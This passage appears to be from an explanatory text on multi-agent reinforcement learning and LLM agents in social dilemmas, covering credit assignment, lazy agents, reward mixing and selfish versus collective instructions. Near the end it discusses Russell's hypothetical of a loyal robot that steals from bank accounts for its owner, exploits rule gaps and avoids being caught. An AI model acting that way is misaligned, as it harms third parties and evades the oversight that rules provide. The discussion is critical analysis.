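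In 2000, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that solving these problems is NEXP-complete, even with two agents and a limited number of steps. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems, such as whether any joint plan earns at least 100 points, for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows exponentially with problem size. "Complete" means that no problem in the class is harder. Mathematicians have proved that some problems in NEXP can't be solved quickly, so no method can find the best joint plan quickly in every case.

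The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose two agents each choose between two actions at every step and receive one of two signals between steps. Over five steps, an agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different situations, one for each sequence of signals it could have received. It therefore has 2³¹ possible plans, or about 2 billion, and the two agents together have about 4.6 billion billion combinations. The problem would be much easier if one agent saw the whole state and chose both actions, because it could ignore the past and choose the best actions for the present state.

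The theorem concerns the hardest cases, and agents often find good plans without finding the best one. One can also rewrite a Dec-POMDP as a problem for a single planner, but Garrido-Merchán notes that this requires knowing how the environment works. Learning agents have to learn this by trial and error.

### Settling on the same plan

Agents can also fail to coordinate, as Whiff and Poof did, when a common-payoff game has more than one equilibrium. If several plans are equally good, agents that learn separately have to arrive at the same one without a central planner to pick it and tell each agent its part.

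Suppose two robots can carry a table out through the left door, carry it out through the right door, or pack boxes. The payoff table shows their shared reward.

| | Robot 2 goes left | Robot 2 goes right | Robot 2 packs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes left** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Robot 1 goes right** | −20 | 10 | 0 |
| **Robot 1 packs** | 0 | 0 | 2 |

At first, each robot tries its options at random. Going left or right then earns an average of (10 − 20 + 0)/3, or about −3.3, while packing earns about 0.7. Both robots may therefore learn to pack, and once they do, neither can raise the reward by going to a door alone. They end up earning 2, although they could earn 10 and both would be better off.

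An agent that learns separately usually treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. Garrido-Merchán explains that this is correct only if the others' behaviour is fixed, which it isn't while they are learning too. In our example, robot 1 may have judged the left door by what robot 2 did in the first few minutes.

### Working out who contributed what

An agent trained on a shared reward learns how well the group did but not how much its own actions helped. Working out each agent's contribution is called credit assignment. Suppose agent A cleans the river, B picks apples and C does nothing. They get 6 apples, and would get none if either A or B were missing. If C starts picking too, they get 9, and A and C could get 6 without B. The table shows three ways to reward the agents, before and after C starts picking.

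| | Equal share | Shapley value | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A, who cleans** | 2, then 3 | 3, then 5 | 6, then 9 |
| **B, who picks** | 2, then 3 | 3, then 2 | 6, then 3 |
| **C, who starts picking** | 2, then 3 | 0, then 2 | 0, then 3 |

With equal shares, C gets as much as the others while doing nothing. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is the average amount an agent adds when the agents join the group one at a time, taken over every possible order. When all three work, A adds nothing if it joins first, 6 apples if it joins second and 9 if it joins last, for an average of 5. The three Shapley values always add up to the total.

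The difference reward, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed around 2000, is

D = total with the agent − total without it

C's difference reward is 6 − 6 = 0 while it does nothing and 9 − 6 = 3 once it picks. C can't change the total the group would get without it, so anything C does to raise its difference reward raises the group's total by the same amount. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments use the same subtraction. The difference rewards in the second case add up to 15, although there are only 9 apples. This would be a problem if the designer had to pay the rewards in money, but they are only numbers in a program.

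The Shapley value can reward an agent for lowering the total, even though it seems fairer. Suppose C could use a large net. A and C would then get 9 apples without B, but all three together would get only 8 because the net would get in B's way. Using the net would lower C's difference reward from 3 to 2 but raise its Shapley value from 2 to about 2.2, so C would choose the net if it maximised its Shapley value.

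Equal shares also rise and fall with the total, so they give C the right aim, but they give it very little information about its own actions. Radke and Tilbury (2023) explain in *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* that when N agents share a reward of r, each receives only r/N. The chance that someone has just earned something also grows with the group. If each agent has a 1% chance of finding an apple at a given moment, somebody finds one about 6% of the time in a group of six and about 63% of the time in a group of 100, so every agent in the larger group keeps receiving small rewards whatever it does.

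The difficulty of learning from a shared reward depends on how much the other agents' results vary, not on the division by N, which the designer could undo by multiplying the rewards. Suppose an agent has to learn whether picking an apple raises the total by 1, while each of the others picks one or not with even odds. It needs to try each option about four times in a group of three, and about 200 times in a group of 100, before the difference stands out. The difference reward cancels the other agents' apples, so the agent could learn the answer at once.

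The designer still has to work out what the total would have been without the agent. In a simulation, the designer can rerun the same episode without the agent. Elsewhere, the designer has to estimate the total. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues published a method called COMA, which trains a program to predict the group's reward for different actions. During training, COMA compares the predicted reward for the agent's action with the predicted rewards for the other actions it could have taken.

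Difference rewards don't solve the coordination problem. If both robots in the previous example are packing boxes, each still loses reward by going to a door alone.

### Lazy agents

In the example, C might never start picking. Researchers call such an agent "lazy", a term that Peter Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017. They noticed that once one agent has learned to do a task fairly well, a second agent's clumsy attempts to help can lower the shared reward. The second agent then learns not to help.

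Like a free rider with an individual reward, a lazy agent with a shared reward leaves the work to others, but only the free rider gains by it. The lazy agent would receive more reward if it learned to help, so punishing it would be pointless unless the punishment also helped it discover what to do.

When Wei and colleagues trained pairs on a shared reward, one agent again did the cleaning and the other did almost all the eating in all ten trials. These pairs collected about 180 apples in 1,000 steps, compared with 120 for pairs with individual rewards. Pairs with a third kind of reward collected about 310, and both agents cleaned in nine of the ten trials. The shared-reward pairs therefore did badly even when judged by the shared reward, since they could have collected about 130 more apples if they had learned to divide the work differently.

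The third reward used the formula that Andreoni and Miller had fitted to students' choices in the dictator game. Wei and colleagues set the weight on the agent's own results to 0.3 and included some aversion to inequality. They chose these numbers after trying several, so another game might need different ones.

### When some selfishness raises the total

Before 2023, several studies treated a fully shared reward as the standard that other designs should match. Radke and colleagues challenged this with a model they call "credo", which mixes an agent's own reward with the average rewards of its team and of the whole group. They trained six agents in Cleanup, in three teams of two, and repeated each experiment eight times. The table gives the average reward per agent and the division of labour the agents most often learned.

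| What the agent's reward depends on | Average reward | Usual division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group | 230 | 4 clean, 2 pick |
| 20% itself, 80% whole group | 306 | 2 clean, 4 pick |
| 20% itself, 80% its team | 299 | 2 clean, 4 pick |
| 40% itself, 60% its team | 250 | Fewer than 2 clean full time |

The agents did 33% better when their reward depended partly on their own apples, and 30% better when it depended mainly on their team's, than when it depended only on the group's. The agents with a fully shared reward failed to learn behaviour that would have increased that reward, since each would have earned 306 instead of 230 if its group had divided the work better. The results therefore don't show that maximising the total is a bad way to get a high total.

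Radke and colleagues attribute the difference to specialisation. When the reward was fully shared, too many agents became cleaners, and each still received its share of what the two pickers ate. When 20% of an agent's reward depended on its own apples, it had a reason to try picking. The two agents that kept cleaning still received enough from the other four to make cleaning worthwhile.

Suppose the lazy agent C starts picking and gets 2 apples, but gets in B's way, so B picks 3 fewer. The total falls from 6 to 5. If the agents share the apples equally, C's reward drops from 2 to about 1.7, so it stops picking. If C's reward is 20% its own apples and 80% the group's average, it rises from 1.6 to about 1.7, so the small selfish part of the reward keeps C picking even while this lowers the total. Once C learns to stay out of B's way, the total rises to 9.

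The mixture also favored an agent's own reward more than the 80% weight on the group average suggests. In a group of six, that 80% is split equally, so each agent's apples get a weight of about 0.13. An agent's own apples get another 0.2 from its individual reward, for a total of about 0.33. The agent therefore values another agent's apple at 40% of one of its own, which is an altruism weight of 0.4 in the terms of the previous section.

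Radke and colleagues hypothesize that credit assignment gets harder as more agents share a reward, but their experiment doesn't test this separately. The results may also have varied between runs. In the run they describe for the best mixture, four of the six agents picked about 600 apples each, so the group averaged about 400 per agent, well above the 306 they report overall.

In the follow-up, Radke and Tilbury let the agents adjust their own mixtures during training. All six began with a fully shared reward and reached an average of 320, compared with 264 for agents that had to keep it. In one run, an agent that had been cleaning gave more weight to itself and its team for a while, then switched to picking, which produced the better division of two cleaners and four pickers. Radke and Tilbury ran each version only four times and call the results preliminary. Also, three of the agents with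 a fixed shared reward cleaned and three picked, a different split from the one in the first study.

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) report a similar advantage for mixed rewards in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*. In their experiment, pairs of agents harvested a shared apple tree while disruptions threatened the supply. Pairs exhausted the apples less often when the reward combined individual and collective incentives.

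### Adding logarithms instead of apples

The shared reward can be something other than the sum of the agents' rewards. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) maximised the sum of the logarithms of the agents' expected rewards, which is the same as maximising the product of those expected rewards. They trained seven agents in a version of Cleanup from *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of social dilemmas for comparing individual and shared rewards.

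With the ordinary sum, the group ate about 40 apples per episode. Only two agents learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing. With the sum of logarithms, the group ate about 120, and all seven agents ate similar amounts.

The first group was trying to maximise the total number of apples, yet it ended up with a third as many as the second. A perfect learner would get the highest total by aiming for it, so the logarithm must have made learning easier. It divides each change in an agent's reward by what that agent already expects to earn. If Ann expects 20 apples and Bob expects 2, an extra apple for Bob counts ten times as much as one for Ann. The group is therefore rewarded more for finding something useful for Bob to do, and Ann's large and variable harvest doesn't obscure what the others achieve.

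Xu and colleagues also mixed each agent's logarithm with the group's. With their main algorithm, an altruism weight of 0.7 worked best. A weight of 1 gave the worst results, and agents with a weight of 0.2 cleaned less. A second algorithm did best at 0.5, though its training was unstable.

They also worked out how much altruism players need in simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma, let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and S the payoff for cooperating alone. With logarithms, players can sustain mutual cooperation if

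α ≥ (log T − log R)/(log R − log S)

In the first section's version, S is 0, which has no logarithm, so we have to add a constant to every payoff. If we add 1, the threshold is about 0.29. If we add 100, it is about 0.65, close to the 2/3 that players need when they add up points. The logarithm makes cooperation easier when an exploited player is left with almost nothing, so the designer's choice of constant affects how the agents behave.

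The experiment has limits, most of which Xu and colleagues point out. Episodes lasted only 100 steps, so agents that started near the orchard had an advantage. The agents trained for 300,000 steps, compared with 160 million in the credo study. Stronger algorithms exist for maximising the ordinary sum, and they might narrow the gap.

### Caring about others without seeing their rewards

Most of these designs let agents see one another's rewards. This is easy in a simulation, but a self-driving car can't read the reward of a car from another manufacturer. Mohamed and colleagues let each agent see only what the others observe and do. The agent learns from its own experience to predict its own reward, then predicts the others' rewards in the same way. If it has learned that reaching the open door earns 10 points, it assumes that another agent at the door earns 10 too.

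They then built these estimates into several kinds of social preference. Benevolent agents gain reward when the others do well on average, while inequity-averse agents lose reward when they are ahead of or behind others. In Escape Room, the best agents using estimates reached the full 17 points, as did agents given the true rewards. In Cleanup, with five agents, groups using estimates produced about as much as groups given the true rewards.

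In Cleanup, the most productive group consisted of benevolent agents who saw the true rewards. They ate 1,530 apples, an average of about 300 each, but the poorest agent got nothing throughout training. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the richest ate a third of the apples. One inequity-averse group that used estimated rewards ate about 12% fewer apples, but each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and got about a fifth of the apples.

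The unequal group had the highest total of any group, so its problem was not poor learning. The total doesn't depend on who eats the apples, so a designer who objects to one agent getting nothing has to change the objective. Better training would at best produce more apples, shared just as unequally. Whether the inequality matters depends on what the rewards stand for. If each agent represents a different person, one of those people gets nothing, but if the agents are robots that all work for one farmer, she may care only about the size of the harvest.

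Objectives that penalise inequality can also lead to poor results. In Commons Harvest, seven agents share apple trees that stop producing if the agents pick them bare. An agent can also fire a beam, which loses it 1 point and takes 50 from its target. Inequity-averse agents who saw the others' true rewards had a reason to fire at anyone who was ahead. They either almost stopped harvesting or attacked one another, and their total reward was −1,935. Benevolent agents who estimated the others' rewards learned to wait. On average they ate their apples four times later than selfish agents did, and they earned twice as much in total.

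In Cleanup, some inequity-averse agents who saw the true rewards stopped eating altogether, because an agent that has just eaten looks richer than one that is cleaning, even if apples are about to grow for the cleaner. Mohamed and colleagues fixed this by having agents also estimate the others' future rewards. But when agents could see only the nearby part of the map, the same correction misled them and cooperation collapsed. Benevolent agents who used their estimates in another part of the learning process kept cooperating.

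In Escape Room, the same agents pulled the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues tried to spread the work by having each agent keep a record of who had been ahead. The agents then shared the work, but their total reward fell to about a quarter of the best possible because they couldn't tell whose turn it was. They couldn't send messages or see the record when they chose their actions.

An agent that judges others by its own rewards also makes an interpersonal comparison, because it assumes that everyone values things as it does. To test this, Mohamed and colleagues made an apple worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Cleanup and 1 point to the others. Agents that estimated others' rewards in this way still produced about as much as agents that saw the true rewards, and shared it more evenly. But maximising total reward would have meant leaving as many apples as possible to the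 two agents that valued them most, while the other three cleaned. No group learned to do this, even when agents could see one another's true rewards.

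## Language-model agents told to serve themselves or the group

A language model is a program that has learned to continue a text from an enormous amount of writing. People increasingly let these programs act for them, for instance to buy things or negotiate. The agents in the previous section had to learn what to aim at from a reward, over many thousands of attempts. A language model can read the rules of a game and answer with a move without practice, so its user can tell it what to aim at.

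Most users who give a model an objective write it in the prompt, the text the model receives before it acts. A developer can also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples or rewards, so that its behaviour changes regardless of the prompt. If nobody states an objective, the model's choices reflect tendencies from its earlier training.

Language models can have strong tendencies to cooperate or defect. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The instructions resembled those given to human subjects in an earlier experiment. As first mover, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time, compared with 30% for the human subjects. Human cooperation rose from 18% under the least favourable payoffs to 43% under the most favourable,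 but GPT-4o's stayed between 94% and 100%. Two smaller OpenAI models trained to reason before answering, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the same game. When a prompt states an objective, a model's behaviour may therefore depend as much on its training as on the instruction.

### Strategies for selfish and collective users

Suppose many AI assistants share an online service that slows down for everyone when they overuse it. They act too quickly for users to approve each decision, so a user can only set a general direction. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied this situation by asking models to write strategies in advance. A model described a strategy in words, then turned it into code that played the game.

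Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 collective strategies and 512 selfish ones for each of three games, for a total of 9,216. The prompts described a collective strategy as "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial", and a selfish one as "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" or "selfish". The games lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many of the others had cooperated.

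- In the public goods game, each player has 1 unit per round and can keep it or pay it into a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally.
- In the collective-risk game, each player can keep 1 unit or pay it towards preventing a disaster. If at least half the players pay, everyone receives 2 units.
- In the common resource game, each player takes a small or a large share of a stock that grows back. If everyone takes the large share in the first round, nothing is left.

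The same instructions produced quite different strategies from different models. Willis and colleagues tested every strategy against all possible sequences of the other players' choices in a short four-player game. In the public goods game, Claude's collective strategies contributed 68% of the time and its selfish ones 8%. The figures were 67% and 9% for GPT, but 39% and 14% for Gemini.

They then formed groups from a single model's strategies and varied the share of selfish ones. In the public goods game, total welfare in Claude and GPT groups collapsed when only about 40% of the strategies were collective. GPT's most typical collective strategy may explain this, since it contributes in the first round and afterwards only if at least half the group contributed in the previous round. If the rest of the group starts by defecting, players following this strategy keep contributing when they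 make up 60% of the group, but all stop after one round when they make up only 40%.

When every strategy was selfish, GPT groups earned almost the lowest total payoff possible, while Gemini groups still did well. Gemini's selfish strategies were more likely to contribute in the first round, which gave the others something to reciprocate. A selfish player can have good reason to contribute early in a repeated game, so GPT's strategies served their selfish users badly when they played one another.

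Adding collective agents didn't always raise the total. In the collective-risk game, groups did best when about half their strategies were collective, because groups with more of them contributed more than they needed to for protection. A perfect utilitarian would keep her unit once half the others were contributing, but the players had no way to agree on who should contribute. In the common resource game, Gemini groups of four did well with any mixture of strategies. In groups of 64, even Gemini's collective strategies reached only the midpoint between the worst and best possible totals.

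### When users copy whoever earns more

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In every generation, the users' agents played four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then compared earnings with one other user and might copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50% if they had earned the same, and rose to at most 73% if the other had earned far more. Occasionally, a user switched at random.

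The table shows the population's state after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 simulations. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total and 100% at the best.

| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| **Collective risk** | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| **Common resource** | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

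In the public goods game, the welfare figure equals the share of units that the agents contributed, which was just 4% in groups of 64. The 23% for the collective-risk game is no better, because 64 agents who never contributed would score 24%. Their score would be above zero because the worst total comes when 31 agents contribute, one short of the threshold.

As with the common fund described earlier, free-riding is more tempting in a large group, where a contributor gets back very little of what it puts in. Willis and colleagues suggest another reason: small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective agents, and these groups do so well that other users copy them. If half of all users were collective, one in 16 groups of four would be entirely collective, but practically no groups of 64 would be.

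This second explanation seems doubtful. Lucky groupings should have mattered less when each agent played 16 games per generation instead of four, yet 40% of users in the small public goods groups were still collective and welfare was 63%. It may matter more that three opponents can easily respond to what one agent does over 20 rounds.

The collective instruction also only partly explains the good result in the common resource game. In groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, and almost half of those users had told it to be selfish. The stock still lasted because Gemini's selfish strategies also conserve it in small groups.

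Willis and colleagues present these results as signs of a risk, not as forecasts. Real users may stay with a familiar brand or may not know what others earn. The three models are among the cheaper ones their makers offer, and they were allowed little reasoning when writing their strategies, to limit the cost. The share of collective users usually fell when the simulated users responded more strongly to differences in earnings.

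### Paying when there is nothing to protect

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used another collective-risk game, in which the prompt didn't give the players a goal. Six copies of a model started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool. If the pool reached 120 units, all players kept what they had left. If it didn't, they all lost everything with probability p.

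If every player pays 2 units per round, the group reaches the target and each player keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, or 40(1 − p) on average. The group therefore maximizes its expected total by paying nothing if p is below 1/2 and exactly 120 if p is above 1/2. At p = 0, there is no disaster to prevent and payments are never returned, so a selfish player and a utilitarian should both pay nothing.

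Four of the five models still paid about as much as they did at other levels of risk. In the original prompt, the pool was a "climate account" and the group "must" reach its target, so Huynh and colleagues tried neutral wording. They then added an opening stating that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows the average player's payment out of 40 units.

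| | No risk, original prompt | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, own payoff stated | 10% risk, own payoff stated | 90% risk, own payoff stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
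| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The neutral wording changed little, but with the stated goal, Claude and Gemini almost stopped paying when there was no risk. Their payments at zero risk hadn't helped the group either, so the change doesn't show that they switched from serving the group to serving themselves. Perhaps any clear objective would have led them to check whether paying achieved anything. Huynh and colleagues didn't test a prompt that told the models to maximise the group's payoff, so we can't tell from their results.

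Even with a stated goal, most of the models also failed to take the risk into account. Suppose the other five players each pay 20 units and the risk is 10%. A player who also pays 20 keeps 20 for certain, while one who pays nothing has a 90% chance of keeping 40, or 36 on average. Claude and Gemini still paid about 20, which would make sense only for someone very averse to risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. Human groups also responded to the risk in an earlier experiment with the same rules. Half of them reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

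Huynh and colleagues also used results from the original prompt to simulate which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. When the whole population was one group of six, Qwen won, having paid the least relative to the players around it. At a 90% risk, the resulting groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model was chosen at random.

Within a group, a player who contributes less than the others can always expect to keep more. If five players contribute 20 units each and one contributes 18, the pool is 2 units short, so at a 90% risk the five can expect to keep 2 units each and the sixth 2.2. The others would copy the sixth player, even though all six would have kept 20 if it had contributed its full share. In a population of 30 that formed groups of six at random, Gemini spread most at risks of 50% and 90%. Players who contribute their share can do well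 on average in such a population because some of them are in groups that succeed. A larger population divided into small groups may therefore do better, although larger groups did worse in the simulations by Willis and colleagues.

### How much the stated goal explains

Other researchers have found much less cooperation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in four single-round social dilemmas. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0. Five of the models almost always defected, including two without built-in reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. On average, the players achieved only 7% of the possible gain from all cooperating instead of all defecting.

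The prompt gave each model the objective of maximising its own points and labelled the actions "A0" and "A1". A model that accepts this objective has no reason to cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, so by defecting it was following the prompt. Huynh and colleagues' original prompt stated no objective.

We can estimate how much this matters from their game at zero risk, where paying always costs a player money, just as cooperating does in the prisoner's dilemma. Compared with the neutral wording, the stated goal reduced Claude's payments by 98%, Gemini's by 93%, Qwen's by 73% and Grok's by 8%. GPT-5.6 Luna already paid almost nothing with the neutral wording. The stated goal alone could therefore explain nearly all the difference between cooperating and defecting for Claude and Gemini, and most of it for Qwen, but it made almost no difference for Grok and GPT-5.6 Luna.

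This is only a rough estimate, because the two studies have no model in common and neither tried the one-round dilemmas without a stated goal. A partial check comes from GPT-4o, which cooperated 97% of the time in Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma but only about half the time when the prompt told it to maximise its points. The order of moves, the payoffs and the version of GPT-4o also differed, though. o3-mini and o4-mini hardly ever cooperated in the game where GPT-4o nearly always did, so a model's training can matter as much as its prompt. Stating a selfish goal probably makes the biggest difference to models that cooperate by default.

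A selfish goal may also be easier to follow in a famous game. In one CoopEval answer, Gemini identifies the payoffs as "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" and then derives the textbook solution. Models' training data presumably contains that solution many times, but it is less likely to cover what to do about a 10% risk of losing 40 units.

### Selfish instructions under different rules

Models that aim to maximise their own points can still cooperate if the rules make it worthwhile. Tewolde and colleagues let the models propose contracts that attached payments to actions, vote on the proposals, and decide whether to sign the winner. Suppose the contract in their prisoner's dilemma requires a defector to give the other player 2 points. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting earns 1 because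 the two payments cancel out. Cooperation is now better in both cases, much as a toll made the better route cheaper for Pigou's drivers.

With contracts, the players achieved 80% of the possible gain from cooperation. They achieved 70% when they could hand their decision to a mediator, which might cooperate if everyone used it and defect otherwise, and 59% when they played repeatedly with the same partner. When partners changed every round, the players achieved 32% if they could see one another's past choices and 23% if they could also see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved. In theory, all these arrangements except the one that showed only partners' own past choices can support full cooperation equally well, so the differences among the others reflect how well the models used them.

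Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users who moved to whichever models earned more. With contracts, mediators or repeated play, the players ended up with at least 99% of the possible gain, compared with 2% without any of these. So copying high earners spreads cooperation if cooperators earn more, which they didn't in Willis and colleagues' large groups. But Tewolde and colleagues' dilemmas had only two or three players, and a contract took effect only if everyone signed it, which would be much harder to achieve with 64 strangers.

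### Training an objective into the model

A prompt has to work again in every new situation, whereas developers fine-tune a model in the hope that it will keep the objective. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi fine-tuned a small model by rewarding its choices in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' points, and their rule-based reward penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated.

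In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, both rewards favour cooperating with a partner who cooperates. If the partner defects, the utilitarian reward still favours cooperating, even though this lets the partner exploit the model, while the rule-based reward penalises neither choice.

Tennant and colleagues report that such rewards could make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had learned earlier, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. A model that had only learned to cooperate would also do well in many such games, so the objective itself may not have carried over. One could test this with Regan's game in which the total is highest if only one of the two players pushes a button. A model that maximises the total should not push if it expects the other player to.

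Lu and colleagues first tried a prompt that described GPT-4o as selfish or moral, which changed its average choices but didn't work well enough. They then fine-tuned it on worked examples instead of rewards. They calculated the best choices in three economic games under two utility functions and trained a separate copy of the model on the reasoning and answers for each function. One copy learned to maximise its own payoff and the other to act like *homo moralis*, who also considers what she would get if others acted as she does, but neither was trained to maximise the players' total payoff.

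In the three games, both copies' choices matched their utility functions more closely than GPT-4o's had. Lu and colleagues then asked them about self-driving cars that must choose whom to save in an accident. Both copies answered that a car should save the larger number of people. The selfish copy's answers showed less willingness to buy such a car if its own family could be the ones to die in the scenario, while the moral copy's answer didn't depend on who was in the car.

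The models also set prices for two competing firms. When the prompt stressed competition, the selfish copy charged the equilibrium price, GPT-4o charged slightly more, and the moral copy charged much less. When the prompt subtly encouraged collusion, all three charged more than the equilibrium price. GPT-4o came close to what a monopolist would charge, and the moral copy again charged the least. The wording of the prompt therefore still affected the fine-tuned copies, though the moral copy's prices changed least.

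The moral copy's low prices are good for customers, but they don't follow from the utility function used to train it. A firm that considers what it would earn if its competitor charged the same price should choose the monopoly price, because that gives both firms the highest profit. The more weight it gives this consideration, the more it should charge, but the moral copy did the opposite. It may have learned a general idea of fairness that includes customers, perhaps because the training examples presented their reasoning as moral. If so, its training affected how it behaved in a new game, but not in the way that function implies.

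### Telling an objective from a habit

Even in a familiar game, a model's choices can match an objective without being aimed at it. One way to check is to ask the model which choice would earn more. In separate questions during some of their games, Huynh and colleagues asked whether a player would earn more on average if it paid 2 units every round and the group reached the target, or if it paid nothing and the group missed it. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but their payments hardly changed. A very cautious player could give the same answers and still pay, but the models also may not have used this comparison when they chose their moves.

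Another way is to look for choices that no sensible objective would favour. In some games, a single model played with five simple programs that always paid 4 units, so the pool reached its target within six rounds. After that, Gemini and GPT paid nothing and Claude paid about 1 unit per game, but Qwen paid 8 and Grok 16. The prompt listed every past payment but not the total, so Qwen and Grok may have had a sensible objective but made mistakes in arithmetic.

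The wording of the instruction can also affect the results. In Willis and colleagues' common resource game, all three models wrote strategies for "collective" that were closer to their selfish strategies than to those they wrote for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". The models may have treated "collective" as a description of the game. A researcher who tested only that word would have concluded that telling the models to serve the group had little effect.

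Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's play in Huynh and colleagues' game is perhaps the clearest example. With the original prompt, almost every copy paid exactly 2 units in every round, whatever the risk. When the risk was above 50%, this gave its groups the highest possible expected total, and someone who saw only those games could easily take the model for a utilitarian. But when the risk was zero, every player lost 20 units and no one benefited.

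## Machines that serve their owner or everyone

A company that builds robots, cars or assistants has to decide whose welfare its products will serve before it knows who will buy them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses this choice in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), using the example of a robot called Robbie and its owner, Harriet. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the main passages in his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, on Overcoming Bias.

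Suppose Robbie is loyal only to Harriet, and Harriet doesn't care about other people. Robbie might then steal from online bank accounts to make her richer. Russell doubts that making Harriet liable would help, because Robbie would take care not to be caught. Even a law-abiding Robbie would jump queues and exploit every gap in the rules. People mostly don't exploit such gaps, because they understand the moral principles behind the rules or aren't ingenious enough to find the gaps. A very capable machine might find the gaps without understanding the principles.

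If Robbie instead counts everybody's welfare equally, it will nearly always leave Harriet's dinner half cooked to help a stranger who needs it more. Russell concludes that nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build it and it would do no good. He suggests giving Robbie some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps depending on what she paid, and having society compensate her when Robbie works for others.

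Hanson objects that if Robbie gives Harriet any extra weight, Robbie could still have a reason to steal or jump queues for her. We can check this with the altruism weight α, which now measures how much Robbie cares about people other than Harriet. Suppose ten people are waiting at a till and each customer takes a minute. By going to the front, Robbie saves Harriet ten minutes and makes each of the ten people wait a minute longer. The total waiting time doesn't change, so Robbie jumps the queue at any α below 1. But with an α of 0.9, Robbie would already leave Harriet to help any stranger whose need was about 11% greater than hers. So no single weight stops Robbie from jumping queues and also keeps Robbie loyal enough to Harriet to be worth buying.

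A reader commenting below the review suggests solving this by treating harming people differently from failing to help them. Robbie could then work for Harriet alone but never push in front of anyone. The designer would still have to decide what counts as harm. Pushing in front of someone probably does and buying the last loaf in the shop probably doesn't, though both leave somebody else worse off.

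Hanson also thinks Russell imagines a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If almost everyone had one, the robots could watch for violations and act together to discourage them. This seems plausible for theft and queue-jumping, which the victims can notice, but less so for harm spread thinly over many people. It also wouldn't protect those who can't afford a robot.

### Choosing a machine can be a prisoner's dilemma

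Suppose Ann and Bob each buy a machine to play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. A loyal machine defects because that maximises its owner's points, while a utilitarian machine cooperates because that maximises the two owners' combined points. Choosing a machine is therefore the same as choosing a move in the game, so both owners buy loyal machines and get 1 point each instead of 3. In Willis and colleagues' simulations, a similar incentive led most users towards selfish assistants when groups were large.

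The owners could do better with a machine that cooperates only if it can confirm that the other machine will too. If both owners use such machines, each gets 3 points, and an owner who switched to a loyal machine would get 1. But each machine would have to inspect the other's programming, which companies often keep secret. Ann and Bob could also support a law that allowed only utilitarian machines, since both would gain from it.

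### Self-driving cars

However, people may not want such a law. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) reported six online surveys of US residents about cars that must sometimes choose whom to save. In the first, 76% of the 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In another survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

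People answered differently when asked about buying a car. In one survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member. They rated their likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both to minimise deaths at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In another survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The program that killed the passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

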